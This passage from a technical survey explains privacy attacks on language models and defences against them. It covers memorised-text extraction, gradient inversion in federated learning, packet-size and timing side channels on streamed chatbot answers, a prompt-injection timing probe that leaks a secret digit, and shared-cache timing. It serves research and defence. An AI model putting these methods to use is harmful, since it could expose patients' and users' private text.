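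For individual books, Cooper and colleagues compared a book in Llama 3.1's training data with a later book by the same author. They set the threshold for memorisation at the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any 50-token passage of the later book, after removing quotations from older works. The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, but nearly a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%).

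An attacker could not realistically extract most of that text. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ samples for a 95% chance of appearing once. At 1,000 samples a second, generating them would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers propose calling a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison and would appear within a realistic number of samples. With 100,000 samples, exact extraction reached 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

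The comparison is only reliable if the controls closely resemble the training text. A test of Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories has to use other mysteries or general prose, because there are no new Holmes stories by him to use. A hospital would find controls more easily, because it could use notes written after training ended, as long as its patients, forms and staff had not changed much in the meantime.

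### Removing duplicates

If repetition drives memorisation, removing repeated text before training should reduce it. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that a model generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, removed exact and near duplicates. The resulting models produced memorised text about a tenth as often and needed less training to reach the same or better accuracy. Deduplication takes some computing time before training but does not seem to make the model less useful.

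Even after deduplication, a model can memorise a sentence that occurs only once, as the translation model partly did. Deduplication also removes repeated passages, so it can miss a secret that recurs in passages that are otherwise different. A patient's name and diagnosis might appear in 40 notes with no two sentences alike, and deduplication would keep all 40.

### Differentially private training

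Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the parameters. It clips each example's gradient gᵢ to a maximum length C, then adds random noise to the batch's sum before averaging:

g̃ = (1/B) [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

B is the number of examples in the batch, and the noise is proportional to C. If C is 1 and an unusual note has a gradient of length 5, clipping shrinks the gradient to a fifth of its length. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether the note was in the batch.

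The guarantee concerns any result an attacker might obtain from the trained model:

P(result with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

Google's VaultGemma, an open model with a billion parameters released in 2025, has ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, training on one sequence can multiply the chance of any result by at most 7.4, plus a negligible amount. If a sequence contains a random nine-digit number that appears nowhere else, a blind guess at the number has a one in a billion chance of being right. Full access to VaultGemma's parameters would raise the chance for an attacker's best single guess to at most 7.5 in a billion.

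The protection weakens quickly if the number appears in several sequences, because ε grows in proportion to their count. With ten sequences, the factor is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, and the guarantee no longer rules out extraction. Deduplication and private training therefore work well together, but neither protects a patient whose diagnosis recurs throughout the notes. To protect that patient, the hospital would have to make the guarantee cover all of a patient's notes together, which requires more noise.

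VaultGemma was trained with differential privacy, and Google detected no memorisation when it prompted the model with 50-token prefixes from the training data. The privacy training greatly reduced the model's capability, however, and Google says it is about as useful as models trained without privacy some five years earlier. Carlini and colleagues had earlier found, on a smaller scale, that only differentially private training eliminated memorisation, with some loss of utility. Stopping training early did not prevent it, nor did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

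### Output filters

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and check its answers against a store of protected text, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's service does. When this filter detects a long quotation, it returns an empty answer and a notice that may name the book. Liu and colleagues believe the filter lowered some of Gemini's scores in their tests. It also interrupted early runs by Ahmed and colleagues, but they still recovered three quarters of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the same model.

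A filter that looks for exact matches misses text with small changes. In one passage that Ahmed and colleagues recovered from Grok 3, the model wrote that an old man gets "a big kick" out of buying a blanket, where *The Catcher in the Rye* has "a big bang". A reader would recognise the sentence at once, but no span that includes the changed word matches the original exactly. Near-copies are also easier to extract. With 100,000 samples per passage, Cooper and colleagues could extract 18.7% of *The Da Vinci Code* if they allowed up to five token changes in each 50-token passage, compared with 12.3% for exact copies. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every exact copy and found that the model still leaked its training text in altered form.

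A looser filter would catch more near-copies, but it would also block more legitimate quotations and stock phrases. Private facts are even harder to filter because they are short. A filter that blocks only matches of 50 or more tokens lets through a patient's name and diagnosis, which may take fewer than ten. The provider must also keep the protected text, or a fingerprint of it, next to the model, which gives a thief another target. And if the hospital publishes its model's parameters, anyone can run the model without the filter.

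## Reconstructing training text from shared gradients

An attacker can learn far more about each training text from a gradient than from a finished model, because a gradient comes from a single batch, sometimes a single sentence, while the model contains traces of the whole training set.

Suppose several hospitals want to fine-tune a model together without pooling their notes. In federated learning, a server sends all of them the current parameters θ. Hospital i computes the gradient gᵢ on a batch of its own notes and sends it back. The server then updates the parameters to

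θ_new = θ − (α/m)(g₁ + … + g_m)

where m is the number of hospitals and α the step size, and starts the next round. In a common variant called federated averaging, each hospital takes several training steps alone and sends only the total change in the parameters. Either way, the server knows θ and sees what each hospital sends.

### Why a gradient reveals its inputs

The simplest leak comes from the table that assigns each token its vector. If "arm" is not in the batch, its row doesn't affect how the model reads the batch, so the row gets zero gradient from the input side of the model. The rows with non-zero gradients therefore reveal which tokens are in the batch, though not their order. Some models also use this table to compute their output scores, which adds a gradient to every row and makes the batch's tokens harder to identify. A hospital can close this leak by freezing the table during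 fine-tuning. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) reports that this doesn't make the model less useful.

The later layers leak too. A linear layer computes Y = XW, where X has one row for each token and W holds the weights. The gradient for the weights is

∂L/∂W = XᵀG

where L is the loss and G = ∂L/∂Y measures how the loss changes with the layer's outputs. Suppose the batch contains only the token "arm", with the vector (2, −1, 3), and the layer has two outputs, with G = (0.5, −0.2). The gradient then has two columns:

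0.5 × (2, −1, 3) = (1, −0.5, 1.5)

−0.2 × (2, −1, 3) = (−0.4, 0.2, −0.6)

Both are multiples of the vector for "arm". The attacker doesn't know G, but can look through the table for a vector on the same line. If "leg" has the vector (2, 1, 3), it isn't on that line. With two tokens in the batch, every column is a mixture of their two vectors and lies in the plane that contains both.

### Matching a dummy gradient

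Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the first attack of this kind, DLG, in 2019. It makes no use of this structure. The attacker fills a dummy batch with random vectors z, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them step by step to minimise

‖∇L(z) − g‖²

where g is the gradient the hospital sent. The attacker then replaces each vector with the nearest real token. DLG and a refinement called TAG can recover many of the right words but often put them in the wrong order, because a token's own vector has more influence on the gradient than the vector that marks its position.

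LAMP (Balunović et al., 2022) alternates this adjustment with a search over real tokens. The attacker randomly rearranges the recovered text and scores each version by how closely its gradient matches g and how probable it is under GPT-2. The next round of adjustment starts from the best version.

### Testing tokens against the gradient

Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, replaced the gradual adjustment with a test of real tokens. If a batch contains b tokens and the model's vectors have d numbers, with b smaller than d, the columns of the gradient normally span a b-dimensional subspace that contains every input vector. A random vector has probability zero of lying in that subspace. The attacker therefore measures the distance from each candidate to the subspace,

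distance(v) = ‖v − proj(v)‖

where proj(v) is the closest point in the subspace, and accepts v if the distance is below a small threshold.

The attack applies this test to the first attention layer to find which tokens are in the batch, then uses the second layer's gradient to assemble the texts. In a decoder-only model, the attacker can extend each text one token at a time, much as SIPIT does with hidden states. For one batch of 32 texts on GPT-2, the attack used the first layer to narrow about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second to identify the 32 correct ones. The attacker can't extend texts this way with BERT, so they have to test complete sequences and stop after ten million.

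The table shows results for film reviews, typically 14 to 27 words long. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap of single tokens, regardless of order, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and batch | TAG | LAMP | DAGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1 review | 7.1 | 31.4 | 100.0 |
| GPT-2, 8 reviews | 6.1 | 6.8 | 100.0 |
| BERT, 1 review | 60.1 | 64.7 | 100.0 |
| BERT, 8 reviews | 25.4 | 27.3 | 37.1 |

On GPT-2, where d is 768, DAGER's score fell from 98.0 with batches of 32 reviews to 2.8 with batches of 64, because the larger batches contained too many tokens. On Llama 2 7B, where d is 4,096, it still scored 99.7 with batches of 128, although each batch took more than two hours. Larger models therefore leak more text through shared gradients. In a single experiment on GPT-2, DAGER also recovered a 512-token court document perfectly, while LAMP scored 10.1.

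Federated averaging gave little protection against DAGER, which scored 95.4 after a client had made ten passes over 16 reviews. DAGER also scored about 95 when clients trained only LoRA matrices, but these had a rank of 256, and many users choose ranks as low as 8. A low rank limits how many tokens' vectors can be distinguished in the gradient. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) describes an attack without this limit. A malicious server tampers with the model it sends out so that the returned gradients contain the clients' data. A client who can inspect the model may notice the tampering.

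### Several long texts at once

Long texts are harder to recover when a batch contains several of them. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) compared four attacks on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, using film reviews cut to 512 tokens. DAGER's ROUGE-L score was 58 with four reviews and 32 with 16. Four such reviews contain at most 2,048 tokens, fewer than the 4,096 numbers in each of GPT-J's vectors, so the limit on tokens can't explain the incomplete recovery in the smaller batch. The published examples show DAGER merging reviews that begin alike.

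SOMP first generates many candidate texts that fit the gradient, then finds a small set S of them whose own gradients add up to the observed one:

g ≈ Σ_{i∈S} aᵢgᵢ

SOMP picks the candidate whose gradient best matches the shared gradient g, subtracts that candidate's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. This separates the reviews much better, with scores of 89 for four reviews and 76 for 16. LAMP scored about 1 or less throughout. Li and Li report that SOMP still recovers meaningful text from batches of 128.

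### Dropout and unknown labels

Tests of DLG, TAG and LAMP usually favored the attacker. The clients trained the embedding table and switched off dropout, and the attacker knew the label and exact length of every text. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the model learns to predict the next token, the labels are the text itself, so knowing them is a particularly large advantage.

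Feng and colleagues developed an attack called GRAB for training with frozen embeddings and dropout left on. The attacker can't see which parts of the network dropout has switched off, so GRAB adjusts an estimate of that pattern together with the dummy text. It then reorders the tokens with a beam search.

On single sentences of five to nine words given to BERT, GRAB scored 87.7 on ROUGE-1 and 64.3 on ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring tokens. LAMP scored 75.9 and 36.4. Withholding the labels and exact lengths from GRAB made almost no difference. With 32 sentences, it scored 53.8 on ROUGE-1 without them and 54.9 with them.

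With 128 sentences, GRAB scored 39.7 on ROUGE-1 but only 13.6 on ROUGE-2. Feng and colleagues consider this a significant leak, but they compared each original sentence with every recovered one and kept the best score. Among 128 short English sentences, one will often share "the" and a common verb with the original by chance, and they did not measure the score such matches would produce.

On single sentences given to a larger version of BERT, LAMP scored 17.3 with its default settings and 76.4 with settings tuned for that model.

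### Larger batches, noise and pruning

A client can use larger batches without obviously harming the model, but the results for Llama 2 and SOMP show that even batches of 128 texts may not prevent reconstruction. The other simple defences alter the gradient before the client sends it.

Feng and colleagues clipped BERT's gradients and added noise, as in differentially private training. The model's Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing, fell from 0.77 without noise to 0.74 with the weakest noise and 0.25 with the strongest. GRAB still recovered a substantial amount of text at almost every noise level. Even with the strongest noise, ε was 2.4 million, compared with 2 for VaultGemma, so the formal privacy guarantee was meaningless.

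Noise stops DAGER more easily because its test depends on tiny distances. Kalikman and colleagues attacked gradients from Google's Gemma 3 4B on 16-token texts. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 reduced DAGER's score from 94 to zero. They had kept DAGER's first threshold at its original value, so a version retuned for noise might do better.

Their own attack, TIGER, uses the same subspaces but avoids early yes-or-no decisions. It adjusts a trial vector to reduce its total distance from the subspaces of 15 layers, and chooses a real token only at the end. With the same noise, it scored 97 for a single text and 84 for a batch of eight. With noise of 0.001, the scores fell to 71 and 19. Gemma's accuracy after fine-tuning hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, so a client could apparently add up to ten times the noise that Kalikman and colleagues tested against TIGER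 without losing much accuracy. Noise protected an encoder, EmbeddingGemma, better, and the weakest level cut TIGER's score for a single text from 91 to 48. These tests used plain Gaussian noise and don't show that TIGER would defeat differentially private training with a small ε.

Storing gradients at lower precision has a similar effect to adding noise, but the results conflict. Kalikman and colleagues found that a 16-bit format reduced DAGER's score to zero but TIGER's only from 99 to 95. Petrov and colleagues had reported scores above 99 for DAGER on 16-bit versions of Llama 3. The two studies used different models and thresholds, and perhaps different number formats.

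Pruning sets most of the gradient's entries to zero. The table shows how this affects BERT's quality and the ROUGE-1 scores of three attacks on single sentences.

| Entries removed | Model quality | LAMP | GRAB, ignoring the pruning | GRAB, adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.72 | 27.9 | 0.8 | 89.2 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 7.9 | 0.9 | 89.4 |
| 95% | 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 87.6 |
| 99% | 0.45 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 85.9 |

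An attacker can see which entries are zero. The adapted attack sets the same entries of its dummy gradient to zero and matches only the rest, and it recovers as much text as it would without pruning. A test that used only the unadapted attacks would have made pruning look like an almost perfect defense.

*AEGIS* (2026) describes a newer defence that masks gradients in the attention and embedding layers. In its evaluation, the defence reduced the attacks' ROUGE-1 from at least 87 to at most 0.5. Given the pruning results, it is unclear how well it would work against an attack designed to get around the mask.

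### Replacing the tokens before training

*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, February 2026) proposed changing the text instead of the gradient. For each original token, its method, GHOST, finds the 70 tokens with the closest vectors and discards those that seem too similar in meaning, including other forms of the same word. From the rest it chooses substitutes that keep the model's hidden states as close as possible to those for the original text. The client then trains on the substitutes, so even a perfect gradient inversion recovers only the altered text.

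GHOST cut DAGER's ROUGE-1 score from 96 to 2 on emails used to train Llama 2 7B, while pruning 99% of the gradient left the score at 96. On two versions of Llama 3, DAGER still scored up to 8 against GHOST. The researchers could not compare GHOST with added noise as a defense against DAGER, because DAGER's code failed on noisy gradients.

The loss in performance varied widely between models. BERT's accuracy at classifying film reviews fell from 92% to 82% with GHOST, to 90% with pruning and to 56% with strong noise. The largest DeBERTa model, a relative of BERT, lost only two percentage points, but the medium-sized one fell from 94% to 69%. Among models that generate text, Llama 2 7B's perplexity on emails rose from 3.4 to 5.6. The 13-billion-parameter version got severely worse on news articles, where its perplexity rose from 3.3 to 58.7.

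A reconstruction can reveal the meaning of the original text even when the two share few words. In one published example, "ends" became "concluded" and "stalled negotiations" became "discouraged tensions". ROUGE counts all of these as misses, though a reader could guess much of the original.

Feng and colleagues also tested attackers who had the complete altered text and knew how GHOST worked. Four strategies replaced each token with a likely original, and a fifth trained a language model to undo the substitutions. The best ROUGE-1 score was 29. None of the five checked a guessed original by running GHOST on it and comparing the result with the altered text, although this kind of check greatly improved the attacks on embeddings.

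## Inferring conversations from encrypted traffic and response times

An eavesdropper on a patient's Wi-Fi network, or at the patient's internet provider, sees only the sizes and arrival times of encrypted packets. These often reveal the subject of a conversation and occasionally let the eavesdropper reconstruct a sentence.

### From packet sizes to token lengths

Web connections use an encryption standard called TLS, which makes a message unreadable but barely changes its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relation as

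size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. If a chatbot sent its whole answer in one message, the size would reveal only the total length. Most chatbots instead stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it so that the user can start reading. Each packet's size then reveals the length of one token.

Suppose a patient complains of tiredness and the answer begins "You should rest". The second and third tokens include the space before the word, so the three tokens are 3, 7 and 5 characters long. If each packet also carries 100 bytes of other data, the eavesdropper sees packets of 103, 107 and 105 bytes and subtracts 100 from each. Some services resend the whole answer so far with every new token. The packets are then 103, 110 and 115 bytes, and the eavesdropper gets the later token lengths by subtraction:

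tᵢ = |mᵢ| − |mᵢ₋₁|

where |mᵢ| is the size of message i and tᵢ is the length of token i. Both calculations give 3, 7, 5. "Try taking iron" has the same three lengths, so the eavesdropper still has to work out which text is more likely.

### Rebuilding an answer

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) treated this as a translation problem and trained T5 to turn lists of token lengths into English. Their attack first splits the list at tokens of length 1, which are almost always punctuation, into pieces of about one sentence each. One T5 model reconstructs the first sentence, and another reconstructs each later sentence using the previous reconstruction as context. Each model generates several candidates for a sentence, and the attack keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

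The researchers trained the models on about 550,000 GPT-4 answers. Assistants reuse stock phrases, especially in their opening sentences, so training on their style helps a great deal. When the researchers used ordinary web text instead, the success rate on first sentences fell from 54.5% to 5%.

| Part of the answer | Cosine similarity above 0.5 (%) | Cosine similarity above 0.9 (%) | Exactly right (%) |
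|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 54.5 | 28.9 | 13.8 |
| Whole answer | 38.0 | 5.5 | 0.3 |

The paper's summary says that the attack accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%, but both figures are for first sentences only. A similarity of 0.5 is also a lenient threshold for success. One reconstruction scored 0.66 even though it said that alcohol can harm "sleep patterns" where the original said "liver function". The eavesdropper would learn that the user had asked about alcohol and health, but not which health problem worried them.

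On live traffic, the attack succeeded on 38% of first sentences from ChatGPT's website and 41% from Microsoft's Copilot, although its models had trained only on GPT-4 answers. It succeeded on 18% from OpenAI's programming interface (API), which sent tokens in pairs. The user's question travels in a single message, so the attack doesn't recover it directly, but answers often restate the question.

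Eleven of the 16 services that Weiss and colleagues examined leaked token lengths, including services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Cloudflare responded in March 2024 by adding text of random length to each streamed message. Later that year, Carlini and Nasr (2024) wrote in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that all the services had fixed the leak. The experiments in *Whisper Leak* show that packet sizes still revealed a lot about conversations in 2025.

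### Detecting one topic

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering, without recovering any text. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it, then sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added random extra spaces to make every query unique, so that stored answers would not distort the timing.

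For each answer, they recorded the sequence of packet sizes and the gaps between arrivals. They trained a set of decision trees, a recurrent network and a version of BERT to classify these sequences. They held back a fifth of the money-laundering questions to test the classifiers on wordings that were not in the training data.

The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) across all levels of recall (the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags). It is 100% for a perfect classifier and, according to the paper, 50% for random guessing in this test. With the best classifier for each model, 13 of the 28 models scored at least 98%. The paper reports 17 models above 98%, but its table lists four of those between 97% and 98%. Google's Gemini models scored 82% to 84%, and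 Amazon's Nova models 71% to 78%. For most models, sizes alone worked almost as well as sizes and timing together, while timing alone was much weaker.

Real traffic contains far fewer conversations about money laundering than this test did. If one conversation is on the topic for every 10,000 that are not, then

precision = r / (r + 10,000f)

where r is the recall and f the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier flags by mistake. Suppose r is 50% and f is only 0.1%. The classifier then raises ten false alarms for every half a correct one, and its precision is under 5%.

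McDonald and Bar Or projected 100% precision at this ratio for 17 models at 20% recall. At 50% recall, precision stayed at 100% for eight models and dropped to 10.5% for four others. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations would produce exactly 10.5%, and 2,340 is a fifth of the Quora questions. The 100% figures therefore probably mean that the classifier raised no false alarms on about 2,340 unrelated conversations. That sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.13%, which would mean 13 false alarms in 10,000 conversations and a precision of about 1.5% at 20% recall.

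Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same work, says that nearly every flagged conversation would be on the sensitive topic, but notes that the estimates are projections from limited test data. An eavesdropper could reduce false alarms by waiting until the same person had triggered several flags, and the classifiers were still improving as McDonald and Bar Or gave them more data. But the unrelated questions ranged from rainbows to job interviews, so the test doesn't show whether a classifier could distinguish questions about money laundering from questions about tax fraud.

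Follow-up studies in 2026 looked at a wider range of targets. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models. Their classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time and the type of request, such as coding or summarising, 76.7% of the time. Guessing among the six request types would be right 17% of the time. For groups of AI agents working together, the classifier identified the type of task up to 90.7% of the time. These exchanges came from only 60 different prompts, and the researchers ran the models themselves, so the study didn't test the defences of commercial services. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that an observer needs access to the network path and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and still gets only a probable answer.

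### From a topic to a whole conversation

In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover both the question and the answer. Their attacker first collects thousands of conversations with the service the victim uses and records the traffic each one produces. The attacker then finds the recorded conversations whose traffic is most similar to the victim's. A language model writes an answer in the style of those conversations, choosing only tokens that fit the observed lengths, and another model produces guesses at the question. The attacker submits these guesses to the service, keeps the one whose traffic best matches the victim's, and repeats the process, much as vec2text checks a guess by embedding it.

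Zhang and colleagues tested six setups on medical and legal conversations and report success rates of 79% to 100%. They count an attempt as successful if the recovered conversation is at least 50% similar to the original, which is easy to reach when conversations resemble one another. The medical questions followed a questionnaire, and the closest questions in the attacker's collection already had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to the victim's. The full attack raised this to 0.96 at most.

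The results for legal answers are better evidence that the attack recovers text. Similarity was scored on a scale where 1 means identical characters. For DeepSeek's chatbot, which sent one token per packet, the attack's reconstructions scored 0.90, compared with 0.42 for the closest recorded answers. Reconstructions scored only 0.49 for OpenAI's GPT-4o through its API, which usually sent two tokens per packet. Attacking 1,200 conversations took about $55 in fees and 150 hours on graphics processors. The attacker also needs to know which service the victim uses and what kind of conversation to expect.

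### Answers that arrive faster when they are predictable

Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This makes the timing of the packets depend on how predictable the text is. If the answer is a list of numbers in order, for example, the large model accepts most of the draft and several tokens arrive almost together. The large model may reject even the first drafted token when the text is hard to predict, and the service then has to draft the rest again.

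Carlini and Nasr found no difference in speed between easy and hard requests for OpenAI's GPT-4 of June 2023, but the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 answered easy ones twice as fast. A passive eavesdropper needs only to record the packets and collect sample traffic from the same service. On ChatGPT's website, Carlini and Nasr used packet sizes and timing to tell medical questions from programming questions after a single message. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also used packet sizes and timing to identify which of ten languages an answer was written in, and were right 49% of the time. The samples can go out of date. In a month-long test, the accuracy of the attack on GPT-3.5 suddenly dropped to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

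An active attacker can learn more, but must be able to add text to the victim's prompts and trigger repeated requests. A company whose app builds prompts on the user's device might be able to do this without seeing the replies. Carlini and Nasr tested the attack on a model they ran themselves, using a prompt that contained a secret number. The attacker added "When looking at that number, is X the initial digit? Yes or no?", with a digit in place of X. The small model always drafted "no", while the large model usually answered correctly. When the right answer was "yes", the large model rejected the draft and the second token arrived late. The attacker could use this delay to tell with 97% accuracy whether the guessed digit was right.

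Hiding token lengths does not stop every attack on speculative decoding, because a packet's size can still reveal how many tokens it contains. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports identifying prompts with over 50% accuracy even after padding every token to the maximum length. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, accuracy without padding ranged from 24% to 99.6% across four types of speculative decoding when the model's answers were allowed to vary. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

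Even if a service turns off speculative decoding, its model takes longer to write more tokens. *Time Will Tell* (2024) uses the total response time to estimate the number of tokens in an answer. This number can reveal the target language of a translation or the category that a model assigned to a text. The attacker needs only the start and end times, which remain visible even if the service sends the whole answer at once.

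### Caches shared between users

A provider can also save time by reusing a prompt's key-value cache when another prompt begins with the same text. If customers share this cache, an attacker can send a guess at someone else's prompt and time the reply. An unusually fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The attacker needs an account with the provider but doesn't have to see the victim's traffic or read the cache. They must guess the text from its first word, so a hospital form with a standard opening and a short list of diagnoses would be a much easier target than a free-form letter.

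*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* tested 17 providers for this leak in September and October 2024. It detected caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache among all their customers. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing the cache between organisations. Separate caches stop one customer from checking for another's prompts, but the provider can then reuse less computation.

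An intermediary can undo this separation if it sends many customers' requests through one account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigates whether this happens at OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. *KeyPooling* (2026) studies similar relay services and avoids noisy timing measurements by using providers' reports of how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache.

If a provider wants to keep a shared cache, it can delay some replies to hide which prompts were stored. *Mirage* (2026) does this without delaying benign traffic, and measures the remaining leak by

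δ = 2 × accuracy − 1

where accuracy is how often a test correctly tells cached prompts from uncached ones, averaged over the two kinds. An accuracy of 50% gives zero and 55% gives 0.1. A better test might find a larger leak, so the measured value is only a lower bound. Reducing the leak further requires longer delays.

### Padding, batching and extra packets

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences against topic detection, all on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve.

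| Defence | Score before → after (%) | Cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each message | 97.5 → 92.9 | Larger messages | Cloudflare, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2 → 94.8 | Text appears in bursts | Google, Anthropic and Alibaba group tokens, probably for other reasons |
| Injecting fake packets | 98.1 → 93.3 | Two to three times the traffic | None reported |

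These seemingly small drops matter more when the topic is rare. In the 10,000-to-1 projection, one model that scored 93.4% had only 2.3% precision at 10% recall. Microsoft believes its padding has reduced the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk. McDonald and Bar Or, who collected new traffic with the padding on for their test, warn that better attacks could change this.

The defences worked unusually poorly on GPT-4o mini. In simulations on most other models, sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk. However, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models already sent more than four tokens at a time, and the classifier still scored 99% on them. When the classifier used only packet sizes, fake packets cut its score on DeepSeek-R1 from 88% to 71% but did not lower it on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

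Carlini and Nasr propose sending tokens at a constant rate, with an empty message whenever no token is ready. Sending a message every 10 milliseconds causes almost no delay but increases traffic by 50% to 300%. Sending one every 80 milliseconds adds less than 10% to the traffic and delays each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. The constant rate hides the rhythm of speculative decoding, but the service must also make all the messages the same size. An eavesdropper can still measure the answer's total length unless the service keeps sending empty messages after the answer ends.

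McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined or never replied. Microsoft advises concerned users to avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN, or choose a service that doesn't stream.

A provider's fix may not protect people who use its model through another company's app. Zhang and colleagues found that the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both pad tokens and send them in groups, and did not attack them. But when an app receives padded or grouped tokens and passes them to its users one at a time, an eavesdropper can see the token lengths again. In a test of such an app built on GPT-4o, the researchers correctly identified which of ten medical topics a conversation covered 92% of the time. A hospital that builds its chatbot on a protected service therefore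 has to pad or group the tokens again before sending them to patients.

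## Adding noise to representations

A hospital that sends embeddings to a partner could add noise to them first. The partner's system would still find embeddings of similar symptoms close together, but an attacker would have less exact numbers to invert. How well this protects patients depends on how much noise the hospital adds and whether the attacker prepares for the noise.

Rounding is the simplest way to blur an embedding, and Pan and colleagues evaluated it as one of four defences against their attacks. If an embedding of 768 numbers has length 1, its entries are typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, in size. Rounding them to two decimal places shifts each by at most 0.005, and the rounded embedding still has a cosine similarity of about 0.997 to the original. Rounding to one decimal place turns most entries into zeros. The same text always gives the same rounded embedding, so an attacker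 who can query the encoder can round the embedding of each guess and look for an exact match.

Random noise rules out that check. With Gaussian noise, the hospital adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each entry. The cosine similarity between the noisy and original embeddings is then about

1 / √(1 + 768σ²)

which is 0.96 for σ = 0.01 and 0.34 for σ = 0.1. This describes the damage to the embedding, but not what an attacker can still learn from it. Differential privacy puts a limit on that.

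### Differential privacy for a single text

Differentially private training does not protect submitted text. For that, the user's own device has to randomise the representation before releasing it. Lyu, He and Li (2020), in *Differentially Private Representation for NLP*, use a definition called local differential privacy. A random procedure M satisfies it if, for any two texts x and x′ and any output o,

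P(M(x) = o) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) = o)

*How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning* (2022) quotes the general principle of differential privacy, that including Alice's data should make almost no difference to what an attacker concludes about her. In the local version, the attacker draws almost the same conclusions whichever text Alice sent. This guarantee also covers anything the attacker later computes from the output, so no denoising method can weaken it.

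The inequality restricts the hospital's partner as much as an attacker. Suppose someone has to pick the right answer from k equally likely ones. Each wrong answer must remain at least e^−ε times as likely as it would be if it were the right one, so nobody can be right more often than

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

| ε | Yes-or-no question (%) | One of 10 hospital departments (%) | One of 36,500 birth dates (%) |
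|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 23 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 95 | 69 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 99 | 94 | 0.4 |
| 10 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | 38 |
| 15 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | 99 |

At ε = 5, the partner could in principle send most patients to the right department and learn almost nothing about their birth dates. It could also learn almost any single yes-or-no fact. These are upper limits for a procedure designed to answer one question, and noise spread over a whole embedding allows far less accurate answers. The values of ε add up when the hospital sends the same text repeatedly with fresh noise, so sending it ten times makes ε ten times as large. The hospital should instead store one noisy copy and reuse it.

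Metric differential privacy, a relaxed definition, makes similar texts harder to tell apart than dissimilar ones. It replaces ε in the inequality with ε × d(x, x′), where d is the distance between the two texts, for instance between their embeddings. Suppose ε is 10. For "sharp pain in left arm" and "sharp pain in right arm", at distance 0.2, the factor is e², or about 7.4. For "sharp pain in left arm" and a tax form, at distance 1.2, it is e¹², or about 163,000. An attacker could easily tell that the text was a medical complaint but would struggle to learn which arm hurt. This suits someone who wants to hide exact wording, but not a patient who wants to hide having a particular disease.

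### Why the guarantee needs so much noise

The usual way to achieve local differential privacy for a list of numbers is the Laplace mechanism. It first requires the sensitivity, which is the largest total absolute difference between the representations of any two texts:

Δ = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁

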